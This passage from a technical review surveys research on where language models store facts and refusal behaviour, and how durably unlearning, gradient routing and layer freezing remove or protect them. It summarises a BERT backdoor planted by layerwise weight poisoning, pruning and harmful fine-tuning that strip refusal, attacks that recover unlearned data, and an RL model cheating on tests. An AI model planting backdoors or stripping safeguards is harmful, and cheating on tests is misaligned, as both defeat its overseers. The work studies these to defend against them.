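A model can have a low recovery figure in this task and still contain information about the correct answers. With three sports, random guessing would be right about a third of the time, so if the 20% is plain accuracy, the retrained models were still giving many of the false answers they had learned. Each false answer also rules out one sport, so the edited weights still contain some information about the true one.

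Probes gave similar results. The team trained them on athletes whose sports they hadn't edited, then applied them to the edited athletes. After edits guided by causal tracing, the probes were most accurate in the early layers, where they identified the true sport almost every time. After lookup edits, they identified it less often than with any other method. Part of this result is unavoidable, because an edit to late layers can't change the vectors in earlier ones. In Gemma 2, training all weights, all MLPs or random MLPs worked about as well as targeting lookup.

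In another experiment, training could switch off about six million weights anywhere in the model to edit CounterFact facts. It switched off 1.3% of the weights in the readout attention heads, compared with 0.1% in the lookup MLPs and 0.12% in the readout MLPs. Unrestricted training seemed to favour the attention heads that move facts to the output, as one would expect if changing a few shared weights is the quickest way to alter many answers.

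### Traces in value vectors

Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, looked for the remaining content in the weights. They compared value vectors with the output embedding of every token in the vocabulary. If the tokens closest to a vector all concern one subject, such as a film or a religion, the vector probably encodes that concept. They found "concept vectors" for hundreds of concepts in two open models this way.

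Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors and mostly suppressed their use while the model was answering. Disabling the vectors directly removed the associated knowledge and made the model less vulnerable to attacks designed to extract it.

Content may be unrecoverable even if its value vector is unchanged, because unlearning might have destroyed the keys that activate the vector or the earlier information those keys depend on. But if the vector is intact, an attacker can try to reconnect it. The benchmark also includes only concepts that have a recognisable vector, so disabling a single vector may work less well for a fact that is a sum over hundreds of them.

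Knowing which vectors to disable gives a large advantage. Guo and colleagues report that Hong's team had earlier tried training the MLPs that contained such traces, but found no way to remove them without already knowing where they were.

### Reaching weights behind a suppressed readout

The four-fact model suggests why unlearning often stops too early. For any loss on the output, the gradient with respect to a lookup weight a_i has b as a factor. Once training has pushed b to 0, the lookup weights get no gradient, so more unlearning can't change them.

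Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that targeted lookup, designed a four-step method to address this problem in *Beyond Superficial Forgetting*. They call layers that hide content without removing it "cover layers".

1. Unlearn with gradient difference in all layers.
2. Divide the layers into blocks and pick those where the forget set produces the largest gradients.
3. Put one of these blocks into the original model, freeze the other layers and unlearn again.
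4. Return the block to the unlearned model, and repeat with the other chosen blocks.

In the original model, no cover layer hides the answer yet, so the block gets a useful gradient. To choose blocks, the team calculates for each layer

K_l = average of ‖∇_{θ_l} Loss‖₁ over the forget set

where θ_l stands for the layer's weights and the norm adds up the absolute values of all their gradients. They call K_l knowledge density, which claims more than a gradient can show. A large gradient means that changing the layer would alter the answer, whether or not the answer is there. The researchers saw a sharp rise in K_l in the last two layers, suspected that it came from those layers' role in producing output, and excluded any block containing them.

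They applied the half-split test to an 8-billion-weight Llama model. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy after unlearning, followed by the accuracy after retraining. The original model scored 99.3% on invented birthdays, 65.6% on questions about hazardous knowledge and 63.2% on the years of historical events.

| Method | Birthdays | Hazardous knowledge | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 23.5 → 87.2 | 29.2 → 66.8 | 25.9 → 50.6 |
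| Gradient difference | 64.9 → 80.2 | 30.5 → 62.4 | 25.9 → 68.3 |
| RMU | 36.3 → 88.5 | 29.9 → 64.9 | 24.2 → 68.3 |
| NPO | 71.3 → 78.3 | 35.6 → 58.4 | 26.5 → 67.7 |
| Block re-insertion | 36.9 → 43.9 | 29.2 → 38.8 | 25.9 → 36.0 |

Block re-insertion had by far the lowest accuracy after retraining. RMU, which disturbs the vectors at a chosen layer, lost nearly all of its effect on all three datasets. The paper also measures robustness by how much accuracy the model regains in retraining, which can mislead. On birthdays, the model regained 7.0 points after both NPO and block re-insertion, but NPO had lowered accuracy by only 28 points, compared with 62 for block re-insertion.

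The advantage was less consistent in a second model, Zephyr 7B. After retraining, the model got 28.5% of the years right with block re-insertion, compared with at least 56% with every other method. But block re-insertion did slightly worse than gradient difference on birthdays, where the retrained models got 47.1% and 46.5% right, respectively. Block re-insertion also gives the chosen blocks extra training, so it's unclear from these scores alone whether the choice of blocks mattered or whether a second round of unlearning anywhere would have helped.

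### Which depth works best

Li and colleagues make the strongest claim for unlearning at a particular depth. They expected middle layers to represent a concept similarly in every language, while early layers handle each language's surface features and late layers prepare the output. Unlearning in a middle layer should then carry over to languages missing from the forget set. They changed one layer at a time in the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B, using RMU and SimNPO, a variant of NPO that adjusts for answer length. They trained on English, Spanish and Portuguese. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over those three languages and four others.

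| Layer changed | Chemistry, RMU | History and law, RMU | Chemistry, SimNPO | History and law, SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9 | 59.1 | 74.9 | 59.1 |
| 2 or 3 | 1.0 | 21.9 | 0.7 | 55.3 |
| 9 | 1.3 | 54.7 | 0.0 | 58.6 |
| 30 | 74.0 | 59.1 | 68.9 | 58.1 |

Applying RMU to layer 2 almost destroyed the model's ability to answer history and law questions in languages outside the training set. In German, for example, accuracy fell from 58% to 1%. SimNPO did little damage at a similar depth, so the method caused the failure as much as the layer did. Choosing a suitable layer wasn't enough for every method, either. At layer 9, a version of SLUG that takes a single large step in one layer's attention matrices reduced accuracy to 0% on both chemistry and the other subjects.

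The failure at layer 30 is more surprising because the model kept giving the right answers. Li and colleagues explain that earlier layers have already retrieved the chemistry by then. This would explain why the content stays in the weights, but not why RMU failed to suppress the answers. Deeb and Roger suppressed answers about birthdays by training the second half of a network, so suppression from late layers is possible. Li and colleagues got the same failure with other learning rates and training lengths. The result may apply to a single layer close to the output rather than to late layers in general.

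Their rule selects layers with high similarity between languages and little clustering by language. In Qwen 2.5 7B this gave layers 19 to 24, and they chose layer 19. Unlearning at that layer reduced chemistry accuracy, averaged over twelve languages, from 42.6% to 15.8%. At layer 12, outside the selected range, chemistry accuracy fell to 1.6%, while accuracy in history and law was slightly lower than at layer 19 (11.7% compared with 13.3%). At layer 23, inside the range, chemistry accuracy was still 33.7%. In BLOOM, a 30-layer model, they chose layer 5, where RMU removed all the correct answers.

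Ye and colleagues also prefer fairly early layers. Their method, which resembles ROME, changes one MLP's second matrix so that the activations for one person produce the representation of another, and later layers then retrieve facts about the wrong person. After they redirected Stephen King to Donald Trump, Llama 3 8B wrote that "Stephen King (later known as Donald Trump)" had moved to Queens as a child. The effect was strongest in shallow layers but weaker in the first few. The researchers suggest that an early change disrupts more of the later recall, but that the first few layers haven't yet combined the tokens of a name into a representation of the person.

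On average, redirection lowered the probability of the right answer from 46% to 13% on direct questions, but only from 71% to 54% on multiple-choice ones. Training the model to refuse lowered these probabilities to 19% and 67%. Redirection thus carried over to new formats better than refusal training did, but far from completely.

Yan and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about depth. Their method trains a probe on one layer to tell harmful content from harmless content, then changes the model until texts from the forget set look harmless to the probe. It also tries to make the result hard to undo with small weight changes, by minimising the worst forget loss within a distance ρ of the current weights θ:

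max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + ρ ‖∇L(θ)‖

The added term penalises steep gradients, which an attacker could follow back to the old content.

They tried the probe at twelve layers and recommend middle to late ones, especially the last. The next table gives some of their results after 100 steps of retraining on the Harry Potter books. Lower scores mean that less of the unlearned content came back.

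| Layer of the probe | Original text | Questions about the books |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.7 | 45.9 |
| 1 | 12.9 | 39.0 |
| 7 | 8.0 | 38.2 |
| 13 | 17.0 | 37.8 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 33.5 |
| 21 | 20.1 | 39.2 |
| 23 | 6.7 | 31.9 |
| 32 | 6.8 | 33.0 |

Of the twelve layers, placing the probe at layer 23 gave the lowest scores, and placing it at layer 21 allowed the most text to return. A real effect of depth is unlikely to reverse within two layers, so much of the variation is probably noise. The model also regained at least 69% of its original score on questions about the books at every probe position.

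For image classifiers, Tang, Tan and Khanna (2026), in *UNMERGE*, favour late layers. They treat the change from training, W_trained − W_initial, as a mixture of what the network learned from the images to forget and from those to keep. In each layer, they estimate the part that responds to a class the network should forget and subtract it:

W_new = W_trained − α B Qᵀ

The columns of Q are the main directions in the layer's activations for the unwanted class, and B sets how much to remove along each. The method removes less along directions shared with the remaining classes. It can't remove a random set of individual images because such images have no directions of their own.

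The following table compares what the studies recommend and how they judged success.

| Study | Content to remove | Best place | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Exam questions in several languages | Layer 9 or 16 of 32 in Llama, layer 5 of 30 in BLOOM, layer 19 in Qwen (although layer 12 removed more) | Wrong answers in every language, with other subjects intact |
| Ye and colleagues | Facts about famous people | Early layers, though not the very first | Probability of the right answer in four question formats |
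| Yan and colleagues | Harry Potter books | Middle to late layers, especially 23 and 32 of 32 | Text and knowledge that return after retraining |
| Guo, Wen and colleagues | Birthdays, dates, hazardous knowledge | Blocks with the largest gradients, except the last | Accuracy on held-out facts after retraining |
| Tang and colleagues | Classes of images | Late layers | Accuracy, and similarity to a network retrained without the class |

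### Why the answers differ

Some of these outcomes can be achieved by suppressing knowledge without removing it. To make a model answer wrongly in seven languages, a method only has to disrupt something that all seven use, and a middle layer is a sensible place to look for it. Li and colleagues argue that RMU at layer 9 removed the chemistry knowledge, because when they converted intermediate vectors into word predictions, the probability of the right English answer fell from 29.4% to 1.5% after RMU. But it had been 23.0% before they taught the model the questions, so removing only that training should return it to about 23%. The much lower figure suggests that RMU scrambled the vectors for chemistry questions, which its loss is designed to do, and doesn't show what retraining would restore.

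The word "layer" also has two meanings in these studies. Li and colleagues and Ye and colleagues mean the layer whose weights they change. Yan and colleagues mean the layer where their probe reads the vectors, though training can change weights in other layers. Training with a probe at layer 32 can therefore change weights in layer 5, so their preference for late layers doesn't contradict the preference for early ones.

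The effect of unlearning in a particular layer also depends on the content being removed. An image classifier's late layers separate the classes, so a class is likely to have its own directions there, and removing it may do little harm to the others. In a language model, the answer to a chemistry question has no such category near the output, only tokens that the model also uses for other answers.

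The four-fact model suggests another distinction, between content that facts share and content specific to each fact. Redirecting Stephen King changes an early step that every fact about him may depend on. If so, retraining on a few of those facts could restore the rest, even though the edit is in a lookup layer. Ye and colleagues tested new question formats, which can't show whether this happens. The half-split test could, if the facts in one half gave no clues to those in the other.

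None of these studies had an independent record of which weights held the content. When unlearning failed at some depth, the content may have been stored elsewhere, or the method may have worked badly at that depth.

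## Experiments that choose the storage place in advance

Several teams have chosen which weights would store certain content before the model learned it, so that they could be sure where it was. They then tried to remove the content.

### Why attribution can't check itself

Attribution methods score each weight or component by how much it seems to contribute to an answer. Boglioni and colleagues point out that checking one such method against another is circular. Two methods can agree and both be wrong, for example because both favour readout components. Boglioni and colleagues also cite earlier research finding that these methods pick largely the same units for different memorised texts. Those units would therefore be a poor guide to where any one text is stored. Successful unlearning at the suspected location doesn't prove that the content was stored there either, since ROME's edits also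 succeed in layers that may not store the fact.

### How gradient masking works

Boglioni and colleagues avoid the circle by fixing the location first. Their training procedure has four steps.

1. Before training, draw a random set of weights for each group of facts. Let μ_i be 1 if weight i is in the group's set and 0 if it isn't.
2. For each training example, run the whole network and calculate the gradient for every weight, as in ordinary training.
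3. If the example belongs to a group, multiply each gradient by that group's μ_i. Leave the gradients from all other text unchanged.
4. Add up the gradients from a batch of examples and let the optimiser take one step.

Under plain gradient descent, an example from the group changes weight i by

Δθ_i = −η μ_i ∂L/∂θ_i

so weights outside the set don't move. They still take part in the calculation, and the reserved weights can rely on attention and keys elsewhere to recognise a name. "Stored in the reserved weights" therefore has a limited meaning. If Marta Lindqvist's phone number had been different, training on it would have left different values in the reserved weights and the same values everywhere else. Even this holds strictly only until the model trains on something else. Later gradients depend a little on the reserved weights, so faint traces of the number could spread.

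The idea comes from Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*. Their general version puts an adjustable weight α on every connection through which the error signal travels backwards. If G_v is the signal at some point v in the network's calculation, then

G_v = Σ_u α_vu G_u ∂u/∂v

where the sum covers every point u that takes v as an input. Setting each α to 1 gives ordinary backpropagation, and setting one to 0 blocks that connection for the chosen examples.

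In practice, Cloud and colleagues block the signal at the activations of a few layers. Blocking it at an MLP unit's activation protects the unit's key, but the value vector v_i still gets the update −η m_i δ, because δ arrives from the unit's output side without passing through the activation. Content meant for the reserved units can therefore also end up in ordinary value vectors. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) identify this problem in *Beyond Data Filtering* and fix it by masking the gradients of the weights themselves in every layer, a method they call selective gradient masking.

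### Unlearning in the right weights and in the wrong ones

The Lee team that plants facts in value vectors asked whether unlearning works better when it targets the weights that learned the content.

To compare methods fairly, they needed a score that covers both forgetting and retention. They started with extraction strength. If an answer has n tokens and the model needs the first k of them before it completes the rest correctly, then

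extraction strength = 1 − k/n

A model that needs to be given three tokens of a ten-token answer to produce the rest scores 0.7. Unlearning should lower this score on the forget set and keep it high on the retain set. The team also blended the weights from before and after unlearning in 5% steps to get models ranging from barely to fully unlearned. They plotted retention against forgetting for these models and measured the area under the curve. A larger area means a better trade-off.

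They first tested three existing localization methods on normally trained models. Each method selected a tenth of the value vectors, and the team unlearned by changing only those. In Llama 3.1 8B, the areas were between 0.491 and 0.525, compared with 0.529 for a random tenth. In OLMo 2 7B, they were between 0.508 and 0.542, compared with 0.582. The methods may have selected the wrong vectors, so the team repeated the comparison with a known location.

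They trained each model on 3,600 questions and answers about invented authors. Then they picked a random 10% of the value vectors and trained only those vectors on another 400 questions. Finally, they made the model unlearn the 400 questions by changing either the same vectors or a different random 10%. The table gives the average areas over five random draws. WGA is a form of gradient ascent that gives more weight to tokens to which the model assigns high probability, and DPO here trains the model to prefer answers such as "I don't know".

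| Model | Method | Same value vectors | Other value vectors | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | WGA | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.37 |
| OLMo 2 7B | WGA | 0.605 | 0.609 | 0.64 |
| OLMo 2 7B | NPO | 0.639 | 0.638 | 0.52 |
| OLMo 2 7B | DPO | 0.568 | 0.561 | 0.36 |
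| OLMo 2 7B | RMU | 0.439 | 0.437 | 0.62 |

Unlearning in the place where the content was stored made no reliable difference compared with unlearning elsewhere. A second measure, the quality of forgetting when general performance has dropped by 5%, gave the same result, with every p-value above 0.3. A test on invented personal records also found little difference, with areas of 0.482 for unlearning in the vectors that stored the records and 0.473 for unlearning in others.

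The choice of method mattered far more than the choice of weights. Switching from NPO to DPO in Llama lowers the area by more than 0.12, while no gap in the table exceeds 0.007. High p-values don't prove that two conditions are equal, however, and five draws could miss a small effect.

#### Why other weights work as well

One possible objection is that all four methods train the value vectors indirectly, by rewarding a change in the answers or in a late internal vector without specifying what the value vectors should become. Lee and colleagues therefore tried a more direct objective, training each MLP's output to match that of the model before it was trained on the 400 questions. Vectors that had never learned the content could reproduce those outputs about as well as the vectors that had.

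The key-value formula makes this less surprising. Suppose that learning the facts added Δv_i to each value vector in the reserved set T. For one token, this changes the layer's output by

D = Σ_{i in T} m_i Δv_i

Now add u_j to each vector in some other set R. The layer's output returns to what it was if

Σ_{j in R} m_j u_j = −D

and one solution is u_j = −m_j D / Σ m_k², where the sum runs over R. The only requirement is that the token activates at least one key in R. Every further token adds another equation of this kind. All of them have a common solution as long as the tokens' activation patterns over R are linearly independent, and with too many tokens the cancelling becomes approximate.

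The cancelling leaves every Δv_i in place, so the vectors in T keep exactly the values they got from training on the 400 answers. By Deeb and Roger's definition, unlearning in R therefore can't erase the answers. It can only suppress them, however good its score. Unlearning in T could do either. Erasure was possible there in one step, since resetting T to its earlier values would have restored exactly the model that was never trained on the questions.

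Lee and colleagues conclude that effective unlearning doesn't depend on a fixed set of weights. Their evidence is good for the model's answers, but to show the same for what remains in the weights, they would have needed to retrain the unlearned models on part of the forgotten content, and they report no such test. They used extraction strength to estimate how much knowledge remains in the weights, but like other measures based on answers, it can't distinguish a fact that is still stored but cancelled from one that is missing.

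They also note that training 10% of the value vectors is an artificial way to learn, and that models trained in the usual way may behave differently. They chose 10% partly because the model learned the questions about as well as when all its weights were trained.

### Personal data in known weights

Boglioni and colleagues built their testbed, LACUNA, by retraining two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion weights, on the personal details of 1,200 invented people mixed with ordinary text. They divided the people into six groups and reserved a separate random 5% of the weights for each group. The reserved weights are in the attention and MLP components of every layer except the last two, and exclude the input embeddings and normalisation layers. Three groups make up the forget set and the other three make up the retain set, so no weight is reserved for both.

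With 1% or 2% of the weights per group, neither model memorised enough to be useful. Even with 5%, the models memorised less than they did when all weights were free to change. It made no significant difference whether a set consisted of scattered single weights or of whole attention heads and MLP units.

The team measured how well each unlearning method found the stored content by comparing weights inside the forget groups' sets with weights outside them. Their precision score is the probability that a randomly chosen weight inside shows more sign of targeted change than a randomly chosen weight outside. The score is 0.5 for indiscriminate change and 1 for perfect targeting. They tried several ways of measuring the change, including whether it reversed what the weight had learned, and used the best result for each method.

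They tested AlphaEdit, MemFlex (which uses gradients to choose which modules to change) and SimNPO. For comparison, they built an oracle that changes only the forget groups' weights, using simple gradient difference. The table gives the smaller model's results for forgetting email addresses. The retain set contained questions about a different kind of personal detail. The last two columns show the share of tokens in the original answers that the model still predicted correctly.

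| Method | Precision | Forget set (%) | Retain set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2 | 58.8 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8 | 98.0 |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7 | 100.0 |
| Oracle | 0.915 | 1.6 | 100.0 |

The oracle's precision is high by design, since it could change only the weights chosen to store the content. The success of a crude objective on those weights is more informative. In the larger model, the oracle also did little damage to general abilities, lowering MMLU scores by at most 1.5 points, while SimNPO lowered them by 25 to 31.

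#### What came back after retraining

For the retraining test, the team fine-tuned each unlearned model to answer questions about other people whose details it had memorised but who were in neither the forget set nor the retain set. They then prompted the model up to 200 times about each of 100 people in the forget set and counted how many people's details leaked at least once. The models unlearned with AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked email addresses for large parts of the forget set, the SimNPO model leaked fewer, and the oracle leaked the fewest.

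SimNPO resisted the attack as well as the oracle did on the numerical details (phone numbers and driver's licences). MemFlex, otherwise one of the weakest methods, leaked no phone numbers in the larger model, and the researchers have no explanation for that. The larger model also leaked much less in general, which they think could be due to either the model itself or a weak attack.

LACUNA's attack is fairly mild. It repeats the team's earlier instruction tuning, which trained small LoRA matrices in the last two layers, and it uses none of the forgotten data. Deeb and Roger's test retrains the model on some of the forgotten facts, so a method could withstand LACUNA's attack and still fail theirs.

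SimNPO and the oracle also tended to leak the same people's details. For driver's licences, the two sets of people were identical. The team suspect that some details are hard to unlearn, whichever weights a method changes. The sets are small, but the overlap suggests that even applying gradient difference to exactly the right weights may suppress some facts without removing them.

### Reserving weights for a whole subject

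Another way to use a known location is to delete the reserved weights. Cloud and colleagues tried this on a 28-million-weight model that learned to write children's stories. They added 64 MLP units to each of the first five layers and routed the characteristic words of any story that mentioned trees or forests to these units. Deleting the units after training made the model much worse at such stories, while deleting the same units from a model trained without routing had almost no effect.

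But when the team retrained the model on 64 forest stories, the removal was no more durable than RMU's, after adjusting for the general damage that routing had done. This may be partly because of the leak into value vectors, and partly because all the stories could change the layers without reserved units.

Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology, the subject of 3.7% of the text. In each of the 16 layers, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP units for biology. The training rule depended on each article's label.

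| Article | Weights used to process it | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled as another subject | All except the reserved weights | All except the reserved weights |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

The team treated 90% of the non-biology articles as unlabelled. The training described in the second row teaches the model to work without the reserved weights, so deleting them later does less damage.

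After the deletion, the team retrained the model on a mixture that was half biology and counted how much biology text it took to match an ordinary model's loss on the subject. An ordinary model that had undergone unlearning with RMU needed 13 million tokens. The model whose weights had been deleted needed 92 million, as many as a model trained without any articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. A model whose training data left out only the biology articles needed 85 million.

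Deeb and Roger object that researchers who only count training steps lack a baseline, which the filtered models provide. The model with deleted weights was slightly worse at general subjects, though, and a weaker model might relearn more slowly for that reason alone, so the team stopped training the filtered models early, when they were equally weak. The model with deleted weights then took about as long to relearn biology as the one trained without biology articles. But it recovered faster at first, which the team take as a sign that some of its biology had been removed only superficially.

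#### How much was there to delete?

The deletion worked so well partly because the model had never learned much biology. Before the deletion, its loss on the subject only matched that of an ordinary model trained with 15% of the compute. Perhaps too few weights were reserved, as with the 1% or 2% reserved for LACUNA's personal data. RMU's task was harder because its model had learned the subject fully.

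Shilov and colleagues also tried a looser version with 256 reserved units per layer, which let biology articles change the embeddings and the MLPs' second matrices as well. Before deletion, this model knew more biology than the strict version, matching an ordinary model trained with 70% of the compute. After deletion, it matched one trained with 12%, compared with 1% for the strict version. The retraining test used the strict version, so we don't know how durable the removal is in the looser one.

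#### Unlabelled text finds its way to the reserved weights

Labels are never complete, and training on biology in unlabelled articles can change every weight. Even so, unlabelled content seems to collect in the reserved weights. In a separate experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-weight model on English and Spanish stories, reserved some weights for Spanish and left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model performed about as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. The share of Spanish that leaked into other weights fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million weights.

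Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. Once labelled Spanish has trained some units to respond to Spanish, unlabelled Spanish activates them too. These units reduce the model's error, so the remaining weights have less to learn. The update rule for value vectors supports this explanation, since −η m_i δ is largest where the key already responds. Shilov and colleagues confirmed part of it by measuring gradients in the reserved weights and finding them much larger for Spanish text than for English.

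Routing also works for behaviours. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) used it while training a model to solve arithmetic puzzles by reinforcement learning. They added two sets of MLP units to the model, and attempts that a monitor flagged as cheating could change only one of the sets. Deleting that set after training nearly eliminated cheating on the tests. When the model was trained without routing, deleting the same set left it cheating in about 22% of attempts.

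### Do the results conflict?

Lee and colleagues found that unlearning in the weights that stored the content was no better than unlearning elsewhere, while Boglioni and colleagues found that it worked best. A difference in what they measured explains most of the disagreement. Lee and colleagues measured only the model's answers, which can change when other weights cancel a fact. A cancelled fact remains in the model and can come back, and the other two teams tested for this.

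But this explanation still needs a direct test. Lee and colleagues applied the same objective to the right and the wrong weights but did not retrain the models. Boglioni and colleagues retrained theirs but do not report running gradient difference on a random set of weights of the same size. Their oracle differs from SimNPO in its objective and in the number and location of the weights it may change, and any of these differences could have made it more robust. Having fewer trainable weights might by itself explain why the oracle did less damage to general abilities.

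LACUNA's results also suggest that precision is not the full explanation. SimNPO and MemFlex had nearly the same precision (0.515 and 0.500), yet SimNPO leaked far fewer email addresses. For phone numbers and driver's licences, its leakage matched that of an oracle with precision above 0.9.

The precision score measures whether a method changed the storage weights more than other weights, so a method that changes every weight by a similar amount scores 0.5 even though it has changed all the storage weights. SimNPO could change weights throughout the network, whereas AlphaEdit changed one matrix in each of five layers and couldn't reach most of the storage weights. To remove content durably, a method may therefore need to change the storage weights, but it may not need to spare the others. This would also fit Lee and colleagues' experiment, where unlearning in other vectors couldn't reach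 the content. None of the teams tested this idea separately.

Deletion in Shilov and colleagues' model affects every reserved weight, and it doesn't rely on a training objective that can be met just by changing the model's answers. An oracle that trains the right weights can still cancel the content's effect without removing it, for instance by changing one reserved vector to offset another. The success of deletion is therefore better evidence that location matters than the success of the oracle, though the model knew little biology even before the deletion.

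Both LACUNA and selective gradient masking also keep the content to be removed in different weights from most of what the model should retain. Ordinary training doesn't do this, and the separation could make removal easier and more durable even for someone who didn't know exactly which weights held the content. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary models may not store memories in any particular place. They suggest that developers who must train on sensitive data confine it to chosen weights from the start. None of these experiments provides a way to find where a model stores Marta's number if it learned the number through ordinary training.

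### None of these experiments isolates depth

Lee and colleagues drew their value vectors from the whole model, LACUNA's sets cover nearly all the layers, and Shilov and colleagues reserved weights in every layer. These three experiments compare particular sets of weights, so they can't show whether early or late storage is more durable. Cloud and colleagues reserved units only in early layers, but they compared the result with other removal methods, not with storing the same content in late layers.

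Some studies choose which layers to change only after ordinary training has determined where the content is stored. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) varied which layers of a 1-billion-weight Llama model could change during unlearning. Changing only early layers removed less of the content and damaged other abilities more than changing middle and late ones. *Behemoth* (2026) trained models on artificial facts and found that edits often worked better in a subset of the layers. The best subset depended on the editing method and the size of the change, and activation patching was of limited use for choosing it.

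An older experiment comes closer to planting the same content at different depths. Li, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, trained BERT to give a fixed answer whenever a text contained a certain meaningless word. Such training normally computes the loss from the final layer's output alone. They attached the same classifier to every layer so that the early layers would also learn to react to the word. They expected this to help the behaviour survive fine-tuning, which mostly changes the upper layers. The behaviour did survive better in models fine-tuned to judge film reviews, but the advantage was not consistent across tasks. Because their method trains all the layers at once, it compares behaviour learned at many depths with behaviour learned mainly near the output, and the extra training signal could have helped as much as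 the depth.

For a cleaner comparison, a researcher could use gradient masking to teach two copies of a model the same facts, updating only weights in the first quarter of the layers in one copy and an equal number in the last quarter in the other. Both copies would have to learn the facts equally well, because a weakly learned fact is easier to lose. The researcher could then fine-tune both on unrelated text, or unlearn the facts in both and retrain on half of them. Deeb and Roger's birthday experiment covers only one case, early storage with unlearning in the late half. To test whether the birthdays came back because they were stored early, a researcher would also have to unlearn in the early half, and repeat both versions with birthdays stored in the late half.

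## Where safety training and planted behaviours sit, and how long they last

Developers also want some of the behaviours they train into models to last, and the most studied of these is refusal. After pretraining, a developer trains a chat model to decline harmful requests. Customers may then fine-tune the model for their own purposes, which can weaken refusal even when their data is harmless. If refusal depended on a known set of layers or weights, the developer could freeze them before anyone else trained the model.

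### Safety layers and safety-critical weights

*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) identifies a short run of layers that models need to tell malicious requests from ordinary ones. It calls these safety layers and places them in the middle of the network, although in the 32-layer Llama 3 8B they are layers 6 to 12, all in the first half. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) also places refusal in the middle of the network, particularly in the MLPs.

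Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for individual weights instead. They worked with Llama 2 chat models and gave each weight w the score

score = |w · ∂L/∂w|

where L is the model's loss on refusals of harmful requests. Setting w to zero changes the loss by roughly −w · ∂L/∂w, so the score estimates how much refusal depends on that weight.

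Removing the weights with the highest scores stopped the 7-billion-weight model from refusing, but it also lowered average accuracy on six general tests from 58% to about 35%. Refusal evidently depends on many weights that the model also needs for everything else. The team therefore calculated the same score on ordinary instructions and kept in the model any weight that was important for those too. Removing only the other high-scoring weights, less than 3% of the total, made the model comply with more than 90% of harmful requests while general accuracy stayed above 50%.

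Probes were worse at finding the parts of the model that refusal depends on. Probes on more than half of the model's attention heads could tell harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. But removing the heads with the best probes damaged refusal less than removing the weights chosen by score, when general accuracy was the same. Information about harm is available in many places that refusal doesn't depend on.

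These removal experiments show that the original model needs certain weights in order to refuse. But as with facts, protecting those weights may not preserve the behaviour.

### Whether freezing preserves refusal

Li, Yao and colleagues report that freezing the safety layers during fine-tuning preserves much of the model's security. Wei and colleagues got a less encouraging result when they froze the weights with the highest safety scores and fine-tuned the model on ordinary instructions from Alpaca. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the model no longer refused.

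| Weights frozen (%) | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53 | 91 | 94 |
| 9.6 | 52 | 92 | 94 |
| 28.8 | 38 | 91 | 94 |
| 48.1 | 34 | 91 | 94 |
| 67.3 | 23 | 85 | 89 |

Freezing helped with ten examples, but with a hundred it made almost no difference, even with two thirds of the weights frozen. The comparison lacks a control that freezes randomly chosen weights, so part of the benefit at ten examples could come from having fewer weights to train.

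Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) included such a control in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*. They took four models for which Li, Yao and colleagues had published safety layers, froze those layers, and fine-tuned the rest on 100 harmful requests with compliant answers. As the control, they froze the same number of layers elsewhere in the network. Fine-tuning on harmful requests is a harder test than the original, which used ordinary instructions or data that plants a hidden trigger. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests refused, as a range over three runs.

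| Model | Safety layers | Before fine-tuning | Nothing frozen | Safety layers frozen | Other layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 6–12 | 98–100 | 0–1 | 0–1 | 0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 6–14 | 99–100 | 1–13 | 0–10 | 5–14 |
| Gemma 2B | 6–11 | 93–97 | 1–9 | 12–19 | 4–15 |
| Phi-3 mini | 11–15 | 99–100 | 1 | 1–5 | 0–3 |

Freezing the safety layers did no better than freezing other layers. The team then made their own estimate of where refusal breaks down in six more models and froze every layer up to that depth, which was always at least half of the network. After fine-tuning, these models refused at most 3% of harmful requests.

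The refusal counts relied on typical refusal phrases, so they missed some of what freezing preserved. A separate model, Llama-Guard, rated fewer answers unsafe for all six models when the layers up to the estimated depth were frozen. The share rated unsafe fell from 89–95% to 23–63% in the 13-billion-weight OLMo 2, but only from 94–98% to 89–92% in Llama 3.1 8B. Answers that contained no refusal phrase but were still rated safe rose from 7% to 30% of the total, and two thirds of them included a legal or ethical warning. Freezing the same number of layers elsewhere had little of this effect, so the position of the frozen layers did affect the content of the answers.

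Position also mattered when there were few harmful examples. With its first 18 layers frozen, Llama 3.1 8B still refused harmful requests after training on five or ten harmful examples, but not after 25. When 5% of a set of 100 examples was harmful, the model refused 74% to 92% of harmful requests and still learned the intended task. At 15%, it refused only 8% to 14%. Freezing these layers could help a provider whose customers upload a few bad examples by accident, but it would not protect against someone who chooses how many to include.

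### The depth at which refusal breaks down can move

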